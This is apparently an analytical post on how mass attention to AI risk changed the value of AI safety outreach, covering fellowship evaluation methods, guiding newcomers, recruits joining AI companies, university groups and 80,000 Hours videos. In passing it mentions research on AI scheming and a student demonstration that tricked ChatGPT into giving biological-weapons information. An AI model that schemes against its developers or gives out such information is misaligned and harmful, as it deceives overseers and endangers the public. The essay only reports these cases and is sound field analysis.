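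In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni, mostly from its later cohorts, about how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was greater skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The accompanying commentary ranks contacts and CVs above skill, which the counts don't support. Alumni of recent cohorts don't say that MATS introduced them to the field. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Still, even if public attention has made free books less valuable, it doesn't provide skills, CVs, contacts or references, so it can't have replaced much of what these alumni valued.

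Keeping people in the field is another sign of success that needs a comparison. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a preliminary estimate that around 80 per cent of alumni of nine fellowships still work in AI safety. The fellowships have changed very little if 75 per cent of similar people who never did one also work there, but a great deal if only 20 per cent do.

### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

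The obvious comparison group for participants is applicants who narrowly missed a place. Thomas-Walters looked at what 17 programmes had published, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants, although all of them score applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. AI Safety Camp, one of the programmes with the least money, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

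Someone replying on behalf of MATS gave a less flattering explanation for the camp's openness, saying the camp had struggled to raise money and needed the evidence. They also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never made the investigations public. The funder may therefore know more about p0 than outsiders can check.

Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity, a method that works when a programme ranks applicants by score and admits everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff should resemble those just below it in ability and motivation, so admission is the main difference between them. Eighteen months after the decision, researchers would check who in each group works full time on AI safety. They could find most of this on LinkedIn without surveying anyone.

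Suppose that 80 per cent of the applicants just above the line work in the field by then, and 60 per cent of those just below it. Then p1 is 80 per cent and p0 is 60 per cent for applicants of that standard. The fellowship raised the share by 20 percentage points, so a quarter of the fellows who entered the field did so because of it. A programme that presented the full 80 per cent as its effect would be claiming four times the real figure.

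The method works only if selectors can't tell apart the people near the cutoff, and they probably can't. One senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. Of the two who did best, one had started out "somewhat above average" and the other "below average". MATS's application forms were also only weakly linked to its mentors' later ratings, which is further evidence that selectors can't make such fine distinctions.

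The comparison may also be possible within a single programme. Thomas-Walters worries that most programmes are too small to study alone and suggests pooling their data, but MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and put 63 people on its waiting list. If an outcome occurred in 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other, groups of that size would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would be crude because some of the 126 were far above the admission cutoff and some of the 63 may have got in later. An analysis confined to people close to the cutoff would need several cohorts.

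Even a careful study would have trouble accounting for what applicants do after MATS rejects them. Many narrowly rejected applicants join another fellowship, so the study would compare MATS with Pivotal or SPAR rather than with no fellowship, and would understate how useful fellowships are as a whole. Others get discouraged and leave the field. They might have stayed if MATS had never existed, so their leaving would make MATS look more useful than it is.

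The comparison also can't account for replaceability. If a fellow and a near miss apply for the same job and the fellow gets it, the fellowship appears to have added one person to the field, even though the employer would have filled the job anyway. To detect this, researchers would have to ask employers whom they would otherwise have hired.

Programmes would also need permission to reuse the scores and histories that people submitted to win a place. Thomas-Walters advises them to ask past applicants for consent, or at least to document a legitimate reason and remove names, and to add a consent box to future forms. A commenter worried that a programme could run the analysis privately and share it only if the result was good. Committing in advance to the outcome measure and to publication would mostly prevent this.

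Near misses could also show whether p0 has risen since 2023. A programme that has kept its records could compare the share of its 2022 near misses who were working in the field eighteen months later with the same share for 2024. If the share rose from 30 to 60 per cent, people of that standard had become much more likely to enter the field without the programme. However, more jobs and more rival fellowships could produce the same rise, so it would be evidence that fellowships had become less necessary, but only indirect evidence that public attention was the reason.

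### Drawing lots

Randomising would remove the doubt about whether the groups were alike. One commenter under Thomas-Walters's article suggested that MATS admit one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, objected that there may be only a few years until AGI, that every cohort counts, and that choosing even slightly worse fellows could do significant harm. His objection is strongest for the applicants whom everyone wants and much weaker for the forty people competing for the last twenty places, because the selectors' ranking of those people is close to guesswork.

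Another commenter suggests randomly assigning applicants to different programmes and comparing their progress. That could show which programme works best, but not how many people would have entered the field without any of them.

These studies would cover only people who had found a programme and applied to it, so they can't measure the effect of first-contact outreach, which aims to reach people who wouldn't have applied. To measure that, an organiser could take a list of computer science students, invite a random half to a course, and follow everyone on the list. The proportion of uninvited students who enter the field is p0 for that kind of student, and the difference between the two halves is the effect of the invitation. Students who ignore the invitation have to stay in the invited half, since dropping them would leave only the keenest students there to compare with everyone in the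 other half. Invited students might also pass the reading list to uninvited friends, which would make the effect look smaller and is one reason to randomise whole universities instead.

A trial of outreach needs many students because few people enter with or without it. In the invented example from before the attention, 1 per cent of people entered with outreach and 0.1 per cent without. An organiser would need about 1,100 students in each half of the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, even if everyone who got an invitation came. In the case where attention mostly replaces outreach, the rates are 1.2 and 0.8 per cent, and each half would need nearly 10,000. If attention has raised p0, it has also made the effect of outreach much harder to measure, and an organiser who ran a small trial and found no effect would have learned very little.

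Organisers could reduce the numbers needed by counting a more common outcome, such as whether a student applies to any fellowship within a year, or by starting with people who have already shown some interest. The British Columbia group had 58 applicants for its first introductory course and took 32. If it had chosen them by lot, the 26 left out would have been a fair comparison group, though it might occasionally have turned away someone promising. One group of that size is far too small to learn from, but thirty would have nearly 1,000 participants and about 800 people left out, enough to detect a rise from 2.5 to 5 per cent in the share who go on to work in the field.

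## Does mass attention make it more valuable to guide newcomers?

Outreach can still help people who would have entered the field anyway, and mass attention brings more of them. Some of these newcomers run laboratories, newspapers or government departments, where a small improvement may matter more than a student's whole career.

### The argument of 2023

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, a member of the effective altruism movement argued on its online forum for guiding newcomers. These were mostly governments, journalists, academics and think tanks that had just begun to take AI risk seriously. A year earlier, anyone who wanted to prevent an AI takeover would almost certainly have dealt with effective altruists or read LessWrong. Now they could turn to Yoshua Bengio or the British government instead. The newcomers could also do things the older community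 couldn't. A government could make AI companies submit their models to outside auditors, and a professor could turn a whole laboratory over to alignment.

The writer thought guiding newcomers was urgent. Their first decisions would probably shape their later ones, so it would be easier to influence a new laboratory's research plan than to redirect it years later. The older community's influence might already be at its peak, because more famous people were about to replace it in the debate. The writer also thought its members wouldn't help enough unless somebody urged them to, because they were used to working alone, they had their own jargon, and some had spent years hearing their concern dismissed as science fiction by the kind of people who now wanted advice.

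Under the proposal, people with credentials that outsiders recognised, such as a doctorate in machine learning, would spend a little less time on their own work and more on meeting newcomers, explaining existing research in plain language and doing useful jobs that nobody else wanted. Theorists absorbed in abstract problems could carry on as before. Everyone could at least avoid putting people off, perhaps by dropping the term "P(doom)".

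The writer had several doubts. Alignment researchers might already be doing much of this, and the newcomers might not want their help. Public attention might fade. Closer contact could help turn AI risk into a partisan quarrel. Someone who spent years teaching beginners might also give up a policy career that would have achieved more.

A sympathetic commenter questioned the word "guide", thinking the older community would often be only one of several parties involved. This affects how much there is to gain, since an adviser who drafts a minister's plan may change it a great deal, but one of two hundred consultation responses probably won't. The commenter also expected a lot of regulation to be bad by default, and wanted the field to call out safety-washing, in which a company uses talk of safety to make dangerous work look responsible.

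### Governments came, and some of them left

The newcomers were powerful. *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science*, noted that the British government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023. It also argued that the technical research then dominant in AI safety was inadequate. An adviser who made the taskforce's spending 1 per cent more useful would have added the equivalent of £1 million, enough to employ ten researchers for a year at £100,000 each. A reading group could not easily match that, although the adviser would deserve credit only for improvements that nobody else involved would have suggested.

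The government also took up the field's concerns. When it announced the Bletchley Park summit, it said the event would focus on grave risks from "frontier AI", meaning systems that might greatly surpass existing ones. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* questioned whether technical expertise alone could deal with such risks. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and outlasted the government that created it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists it among the larger organisations that do technical or policy work on AI risk.

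Other early successes didn't last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in November 2025, called them fragile. President Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. The organisers of that February's Paris summit, which followed the one at Bletchley Park, had dropped "safety" from the title, and Vice President Vance said there that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. By November, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was asking in Transformer (2025) how anyone could do good safety policy when governments had so little interest in it.

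Newcomers' first choices therefore seem to have lasted longer when they created an organisation with staff and a budget than when they produced a declaration or an order that the next president could cancel. These few cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that guidance is more useful to newcomers when they are hiring than when they are making a speech.

The prediction that the older community's influence was near its peak looks weaker. Its influence on governments did fall, but some powerful people later sought out its members. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in February 2026 at the Berkeley offices of their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The alarm that September gave people in the field their largest audience so far. They made up a smaller share of the voices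 on AI risk, but more people were listening to them. The 2023 argument equated a smaller share with less influence, which made the opportunity seem more fleeting than it was.

Attention also brought in powerful people who didn't want the field's advice. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by April 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million. The 2023 writer had worried about polarisation but mostly imagined newcomers who would accept help.

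### Advice that newcomers followed

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail what the parts of a neural network are computing, is the clearest case of the field shaping newcomers' research, and it suggests that guidance is not always an improvement. AI companies, funders and training programmes promoted the subject, and young researchers took it up in large numbers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (December 2025), specialists in language processing complained that the trainees paid little attention to academic venues and kept reinventing existing methods. Demand for supervisors drew some of those specialists into the subject too. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote in a 2024 paper that it appealed partly because students need advisers and funders need somebody to fund.

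So newcomers do follow the field's guidance when it comes with money and mentors, but whether they did better work as a result is disputed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work in the area. Hendrycks has his own research priorities, and one company's partial retreat doesn't prove the others wrong. But if he is right, the guidance made many people's work less useful than it would have been.

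People from the field also shaped government institutes by joining them. In the same article, Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, despite the administration's lack of interest in the subject. He works inside the institute rather than guiding it from outside, which is closer to what the sceptical commenter of 2023 had in mind. We can't tell from his job title how much of the institute's work would be different without him.

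In journalism, Coefficient Giving funds the Tarbell Center, which trains reporters to cover AI, and is the main funder of Transformer. The funding evidently hasn't secured agreement, since Transformer publishes severe criticism of the field, including of the close personal and financial ties between funders and the groups they support. But paying for new reporting is different from having an expert change how an established newspaper covers extinction risk, which was the hope in the 2023 argument.

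### How LessWrong received its newcomers

LessWrong had to decide how to handle newcomers before the June 2023 argument appeared. On 4 April, the moderator Raemon wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many new users were arriving who seemed to want to discuss AI but had no particular attachment to the site's standards of reasoning. This had been happening for a few years but had become much more extreme in the previous few months.

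The moderators decided that new users would need a minimum score, between 1 and 10 points, before they could vote on others' contributions. Comments from new users would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Posts about AI faced a higher standard than most, simply because there were so many. Raemon suggested that people whose posts fell short should read for about 16 hours, spend another four trying to answer one small question, and then write again. Eight weeks of Richard Ngo's course required the same amount of preparation, but also included a weekly discussion.

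Raemon's draft list of common mistakes gives some idea of what newcomers contribute without guidance. Some proposed an AI that does nothing, which he compared to "a very expensive rock", since other people would still build systems that act. Some asked for an AI that would obey a sentence in English, without explaining how to make it obey. Others argued, poorly in his view, that alignment was doomed. After Yudkowsky warned in TIME that everyone on Earth would die, people came to LessWrong to call it a doomsday cult. Raemon thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme claim, but the site's users had heard it many times.

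This is some evidence that unguided newcomers add little, at least when they write about alignment in their first weeks. However, the moderators were judging posts by their own community's standards, and someone who writes a weak post may do good work months later. The moderators acknowledged that rejecting criticism risked groupthink, and they planned to display rejected posts publicly so that anyone could check their decisions. A commenter asked them to distinguish people who repeat an argument already answered on the site from people who challenge the site's basic assumptions. The moderators agreed in principle, but a tired moderator with a long queue may not always be able to tell the difference.

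Mass attention increased the number of newcomers who needed guidance, but it also reduced the guidance each could get. The moderators wrote that they would ideally discuss the strengths and weaknesses of each contribution with its author, but submissions were growing too fast. They thought the standard should rise with the number of arrivals, because a site can absorb a few bad posts but not many. A higher standard keeps out more bad posts but also rejects more good ones.

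Several users wanted a warmer approach. One newcomer found it jarring to have early posts voted down and would have preferred outright rejection with some friendly advice. Another asked how the site could help people learn as well as keep them out. LessWrong ran open threads where beginners could ask basic questions, which is a way to advise many people at once with little effort. We could tell whether the site was mainly teaching newcomers or filtering them by counting how many of those it rejected later returned with good posts.

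### Less good, or actual harm?

Someone who repeats an old argument on a forum wastes a little of other people's time. Guiding newcomers would make up for what outreach loses in recruitment only if newcomers without guidance were close to useless or, on average, did harm.

John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article. The Center for AI Safety later hired him as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later because podcast clips had surfaced in which he called burning down AI companies' laboratories a fitting response to their race. He said he regretted the language, and he now runs two organisations that warn the public about extinction. The field had a chance to guide him but lost most of its influence over him within a month.

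On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. He had reportedly posted 34 messages over the previous couple of years on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. If he was the attacker, contact with an organised group didn't prevent the attack, though posting 34 messages on a public server hardly counts as guidance. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives. That record is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much violence the organising prevented.

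Rare disasters can matter more than typical behaviour. Suppose 1,000 unguided newcomers each do 0.1 units of good, 100 in all, but one of them also sets the field back by 150. Newcomers are then harmful on average, even though 999 of the 1,000 were useful. Advice would not prevent that harm unless it reached the person who caused it. Nobody knows how often such things happen, so the claim that unguided newcomers are harmful on average remains a guess.

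Insiders disagree about how much their own culture prevents harm. One LessWrong user argued that Yudkowsky and other early thinkers had done enormous good by tying AI safety to careful reasoning, since passionate people would otherwise have pursued whatever ideas spread most easily. Another replied that subcultures often think themselves unusually virtuous, so members should discount that belief. A third thought many people already in effective altruism were passionate but unproductive in the way the first user described.

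Newcomers who receive guidance can still do harm. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* has an appendix on how outreach can go wrong. It can misrepresent important ideas to a broad audience, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. Bergal mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor who went to prison for fraud. He was someone the movement had reached. Bergal's best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the harm, though she doesn't try to prove it in the article. She expects most work by thoughtful, well-informed people to be very positive.

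### Recruits who join AI companies

The most serious objection to recruitment is that it supplies people to the companies that build dangerous AI. In the discussion of Bergal's article in March 2026, a commenter suggested that capacity-building had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if so, it had probably done far more harm than good. The link has some support, since Transformer says that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warned of existential risk, partly motivated OpenAI's founding.

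Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found the charge plausible but not obviously right. He argued that anyone who blames early outreach for the companies should also credit it with the good that followed, including a long public record of concern that people can now draw on. Bergal agreed with much of this. She doubted that, without the movement, the companies would have appeared late enough for society to make good use of the extra time, and thought the world would have faced the same risks "more blindly". Their answer depends on how long the delay would have been and what people would have done with it, neither of which anyone can measure.

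She also argued that a handful of talented recruits might have noticeably sped up work on general AI when few people were trying to build it, but that one more recruit makes little difference to the pace now that so many people and so much money have come in. In this respect, mass attention to AI reduced the harm that outreach can do.

Habryka was mainly concerned with where programmes send people. He thought some capacity-building was predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, he asked whether a programme mostly puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately, rather than to build more powerful AI or become personally powerful. He stressed that this was a simplification and that individual organisations could differ from others of their kind.

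Someone from MATS, replying to a similar worry, reported that eight of its alumni work in safety roles for every one in capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. The same person guessed that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, and thought that one for every 10 "isn't crazy". MATS's ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would be 800 times the first break-even ratio and 80 times the second.

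The break-even guess reflects how few safety researchers there are. Another commenter gave an invented example in which a programme adds 500 people to a capabilities workforce of 10,000 and 500 to a safety workforce of 1,000. Capabilities grows by 5 per cent and safety by 50 per cent, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But if the danger comes mainly from how fast capabilities advance, a better ratio does little to offset the harm of speeding them up.

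Most alumni working in safety or capabilities have jobs that MATS classes as safety, but the reported ratio doesn't show how MATS changed their careers. Suppose that eight of nine alumni would have worked on safety anyway, and the ninth would have become a biologist but took a capabilities job because of MATS. The ratio would be 8 to 1, even though the programme's only effect on the two workforces was to add a capabilities researcher. The ratio would be the same if MATS had turned all eight away from capabilities work, and it would then understate the programme's success.

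It is also hard to decide which jobs count as safety work and which as capabilities. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that three alumni of the early programmes classed their own work as capabilities. One described it as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another was on the same company's pretraining team, and the third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.) Only one of the three answered in time for the main results, so the report puts 1.4 per cent of the 72 respondents in capabilities and 49 per cent in alignment or control, a ratio of 35 to 1. The newer ratio of 8 to 1 could mean that more alumni now go into capabilities, or that MATS has traced more alumni since that survey, which reached 46 per cent of them.

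Habryka's test would also classify people differently. MATS's ratio counts a researcher who studies alignment at an AI company as a success, but Habryka's test might count the same job as harmful because of the employer's incentives. Many of Anthropic's fellows go on to join the company, so its fellowship could look excellent by MATS's ratio and harmful by Habryka's test.

Incentives can be a concern even when the research is good. Transformer describes safety-washing as a sequence in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, present themselves as the responsible people working on safety, and conclude that they must build it before somebody worse does. Every safety researcher they hire makes this story more convincing. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, which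 discouraged people from starting projects they might never be able to publish. But Transformer also reports that safety researchers inside the companies have won substantial computing power for alignment research and are quick to criticise companies with weak safeguards.

Advice could plausibly do newcomers a lot of good. A newcomer who takes the first safety job a famous company offers her may not know what the company will let her publish or whether a government institute would hire her instead. But her adviser may work for such a company, or for a funder with close ties to one.

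### Whose guidance?

Critics of the field's insularity doubt that its members should guide newcomers. Many AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area and London work, live and socialise with one another, and rely on a small group of funders. Coefficient Giving alone put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI between January 2024 and December 2025. Transformer argues that this helps the field move quickly but lets groupthink pass for truth. A newcomer who asks several members for advice may hear the same opinion from each of them.

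The article's best example concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. A group of researchers who take this risk seriously compared the study of scheming to the ape language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted apes to talk read too much into the apes' behaviour. They noted that most papers reporting rogue behaviour come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected it. Outsiders without that expectation could catch mistakes that insiders miss, but only if guidance doesn't teach them to expect the same thing.

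Guidance can hurt a field even when it improves the prospects of each person who follows it. If ten researchers each choose a different approach with an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one approach works is about 65 per cent. Now suppose an adviser persuades them all to join the most promising project, which has a 30 per cent chance. Each researcher is three times as likely to be working on something that succeeds, but if the field needs only one success, its chance has fallen by more than half. The example favours independent work, since ten people may get further together than apart, and LessWrong's moderators found that unguided newcomers often arrive with the same few ideas.

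The field is also less uniform than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reported interviews with 17 experts and found more opposition than the interviewers had expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Transformer's account of a survey of 17 experts about the AI safety community's mistakes lists insularity and overly theoretical argument among the main complaints. People who say this about themselves might give newcomers better advice than the critics fear. Still, an outsider who took a junior job might see less of that openness. One reader of Transformer wrote that people who join these organisations and doubt the "doom thinking" are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". The comment is anonymous, but Transformer's articles describe the same habits from the inside.

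Outsiders could supply skills that the field lacks, above all in politics. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless and that the people who organise will shape the result. He would bring in voters who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction, the concern the field exists to address. A 2025 poll by Seismic lends some support to both views. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so it might be hard to get onto the agenda without allies, who might also give it up first.

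This kind of dilution also happens in small groups, such as the British Columbia group, where members worried about extinction were in the minority. Whether it is a loss depends on the group's purpose. In a group meant to find a few alignment researchers, members who care about deepfakes may crowd those researchers out. But they may be the most useful members of a group meant to build support for regulation, where an organiser who steers them all towards technical research is giving bad advice. Transformer acknowledges that there are no hard numbers to show that a more diverse movement would make regulation easier to pass, though the field has none to support staying small either.

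### Where the argument holds

The counterargument is strongest for new institutions. Governments entered the field with more money and authority than it had, and at least one of the organisations they created survived when political interest faded. Someone who joined or advised such an organisation in its first year could have influenced its hiring and research for years. This opportunity may recur if the alarm of September 2026 leads governments to set up new bodies, though few student groups or introductory courses are in a position to take it.

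The conditions that would make guidance more valuable are only partly in place for individual newcomers. More of them are arriving, many know little about the work, and the 2023 warning that good guidance wouldn't happen by default was partly right. Funders paid for courses and fellowships on a large scale, but these mostly serve people who want to become the kinds of researchers or policy specialists the field already has. Experienced political organisers and academics with different methods had fewer options. Even for students, career counts such as the MATS ratio measure where people work, not whether advice improved their work.

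There is little support for the idea that unguided newcomers are harmful on average, so a higher p0 probably hasn't made outreach more valuable by itself. The number of good guides also hasn't kept up with the number of newcomers. LessWrong's moderators couldn't coach everyone who arrived in the spring of 2023, when far fewer people had heard the argument than have now.

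## Which kinds of outreach lost value, and which kept it?

A free book gives a newcomer information and an argument. A retreat adds conversations with people who already do the work, a bootcamp teaches skills, and a headhunter introduces the newcomer to an employer. Public attention replaces some of these well and others poorly. The middle column of the table is a judgement based on the surveys, application figures and career histories.

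| What the newcomer gets | Does public attention now supply it? | Outreach that mainly supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| News that AI might cause a catastrophe | Mostly | Advertisements, stalls, introductory talks |
| The argument for believing it | Partly, and usually in a short version | Books, long videos, reading groups |
| Contact with people in the field | Hardly at all | University groups, retreats, conferences |
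| Skills | No | Bootcamps, research fellowships |
| A way into a job | No, and it brings more competitors | Fellowships, career advice, headhunting |

Whether outreach kept its value also depends on the audience. A computing student who reads a worrying headline can sign up for an online course the same evening. A minister's adviser who reads the same headline is unlikely to take an eight-week course, and will probably hear about AI next from a lobbyist.

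### First contact with computing students

The claim that outreach lost value is most convincing for computing students. They follow AI closely, and most of them have now heard that some researchers fear extinction, so a leaflet with only that message gives them little new information. A book or talk can still persuade people who already know about the risk, and can also tell them about jobs working on it. The Harvard event persuaded people who had heard a moderate amount about AI risk almost as much as those who had heard a little.

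Nobody has published a trial of first-contact outreach to these students, but 80,000 Hours has reported what happened when it paid to reach a broader young audience. Between 2023 and mid-2025, it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsoring YouTubers. Its newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. In 2025 the organisation concluded from an internal analysis that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising people cheaply enough, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

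This supports the claim less than it seems to. According to the analysis, the problem was who responded to the advertisements, and 80,000 Hours didn't say that those people would have come anyway. Some had presumably responded to advice about other causes, since 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus only in 2025. It also kept its book giveaway, which sent out about 32,000 books in 2024, because the findings about advertisements didn't apply to the giveaway.

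The results of the cut suggest the opposite. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that visits to its website fell in 2025, mainly because it had scaled back the marketing that brought in newsletter subscribers. If public attention had been bringing many people to the site, less marketing should have made little difference. But the lost visits may have been the least valuable ones, which was the reason for the cut.

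Personal advice became harder to get. Applications to speak to one of the organisation's advisers rose from 5,663 in 2022 to 9,444 in 2024, while the number of calls fell from 1,423 to 1,317. There was about one call for every four applications in 2022 and one for every seven in 2024. The advertising probably caused much of the rise, so these figures can't be used to measure the effect of the news, but they do show that it is far easier to reach more people than to advise them.

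### University groups

At Georgia Tech, 33 people took the introductory course in early 2022. In the 2024–25 academic year, the student AI safety group received over 160 applications for its version and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, or roughly 110 participants. The organisers estimate that more than 90 per cent of their active members had taken the course, but that fewer than 20 per cent of those who took it became active.

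The organisers nevertheless planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, who they thought would soon get the same skills elsewhere. They had no obvious incentive to make this claim about p0, but it is a prediction, and it concerns skills rather than awareness. They also expected powerful AI to arrive soon, which made slow training less attractive.

The group put more effort into research projects, which students couldn't easily find on their own. No professor at the university had been actively interested in AI safety, and SPAR's remote projects filled up quickly. The group therefore recruited faculty members as mentors and had its own experienced organisers manage the projects. Over 30 students answered a call for researchers in April 2025, and six projects ran that summer. Members also showed lawmakers in Congress how to trick ChatGPT into giving out information about biological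 weapons, and ran a role-playing exercise about advanced AI for faculty and staff. Some senior academics thought the game's conditions were ridiculous, but it was one of the few events they attended.

An organiser at the University of Chicago thought groups should keep helping beginners. A first-year student with no research experience has little chance of a place on SPAR, and a first project at the university might save that student a year on a path that still takes three or more years. Georgia Tech's organisers replied that more than 95 per cent of the new undergraduates who ask them for research already have some exposure to it. Both could be right about their own students, because a beginners' project adds more where students have no other way to start research than it does at a university with many laboratories.

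*Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, written in early 2025 after a workshop in Berkeley, went further than Georgia Tech. It advised groups to seek out graduate students who could do useful research within two or three years, to run selective programmes and small gatherings instead of large events, and to direct some technical students towards policy. Its author relied on forecasts of very fast progress, including a 50 per cent chance that AI could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. A commenter thought the advice undervalued undergraduates, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety have often done some of the best work. The author found this encouraging, because undergraduates are easier to involve.

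We can't infer much from the advice about whether students had already heard of AI risk. Groups became more selective mainly because they thought time was short, so the change isn't evidence that news coverage had made introductory courses redundant.

In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (July 2026), Chin and Rodskog counted AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. That is a big increase on 2022, when organisers knew of about 30 groups worldwide. But Duke, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania were among the universities still without one more than three years after the open letters.

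Chin and Rodskog think a campus group now starts only if a student learns about AI safety without a group's help, knows that support for founders exists, and is willing to take on the role. The founder has to speak in public as the campus's "AI safety person", usually alone, and the students who would do it best are often busy with other ambitious plans. Public attention makes students more likely to learn about AI safety on their own, but it does nothing about the other two conditions. The University of British Columbia fits this account, since its group had plenty of applicants once somebody started it.

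Their project, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, searches social media and personal networks for possible founders, persuades them to start groups, and helps them until they can apply for a fellowship for group organisers. Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR and that fellowship, funds the initiative, so the initiative's leaders have a reason to present the lack of groups at these universities as a missed opportunity. Some of the universities may have no group because few of their students want one. To test this, the initiative could publish how many students join each new group and how many of them later enter the field, alongside figures from similar universities it hasn't yet reached.

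Starting an AI safety group at a university that doesn't have one is probably still among the more valuable kinds of outreach to students. Members can meet each other and find a mentor, which they can't do by reading the news. A second introductory course at a university that already has a large group is harder to justify.

### Mass-audience video

80,000 Hours expanded its video outreach to the general public in July 2025, even though this seems like the kind of outreach that news coverage should replace most easily. It launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel of long, cinematic films about AI risk. The first film retold *AI 2027*, and the second described how xAI's chatbot Grok came to call itself MechaHitler. The team had expected the first to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, gives the results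 up to December 2025.

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Career changes | not measured | not measured |

By March 2026 the two films had passed 10 million and 3 million views, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*.

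The first film cost only eleven cents per hour watched, but those hours may not be worth much. The average viewer watched it for about ten minutes. Messinger, who runs the programme, estimates that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the organisation's website. By that estimate, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first film, and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. She thinks that even at the lowest valuation, the films compare well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile.

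She also judges that viewers are more "counterfactually reached" than readers of the website, meaning they wouldn't have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. This is plausible, since most viewers came through YouTube's recommendations and few were searching for career advice. But someone who would never have found 80,000 Hours could still have heard about *AI 2027*. The BBC made its own video about the scenario, and Messinger describes that video as an outlier success for the broadcaster. Videos like these also add to the public attention that makes other introductions less necessary, since a student who has watched one has less to learn from a free book.

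A film can be worthwhile even if very few viewers change careers because of it. If one view in a million led to someone entering the field who otherwise wouldn't have, the first film would have produced about nine careers for roughly $18,000 each. If the rate is one in a hundred million, it has probably produced none. The team has no good data on who is watching or whether they do anything differently. When a commenter who evaluates animal charities asked what the films were meant to achieve, Messinger replied that the team hadn't settled on a final measure and didn't know how much impact it was having.

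Comparisons between channels have the same gap. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* ranks them by quality-adjusted minutes watched per dollar. This helps a donor choose between two channels, but not between a channel and a fellowship. 80,000 Hours could learn more by asking applicants to its advising service which film they had seen and what they knew before watching it.

Messinger and Floyd, the channel's presenter, felt that their first two films had been "circling around" the message they most wanted to share, so they made their third about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then anyone could read about a misbehaving chatbot in the news. A full explanation of why more capable systems might kill people is harder to find, so a film that provides one adds more to what people can already learn elsewhere.

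New channels are unlikely to get similar numbers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that a few successes account for most of the influence of books, blogs and videos, and that most people who make them won't reach a large audience. Programmes and events can do a fair amount of good without being exceptional, which makes them a safer choice for most organisers.

### Routes into work

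Transition programmes kept most of their value because news coverage doesn't teach skills or provide references. These programmes already have more good applicants than places, so the more interesting question is which work they should prepare people for.

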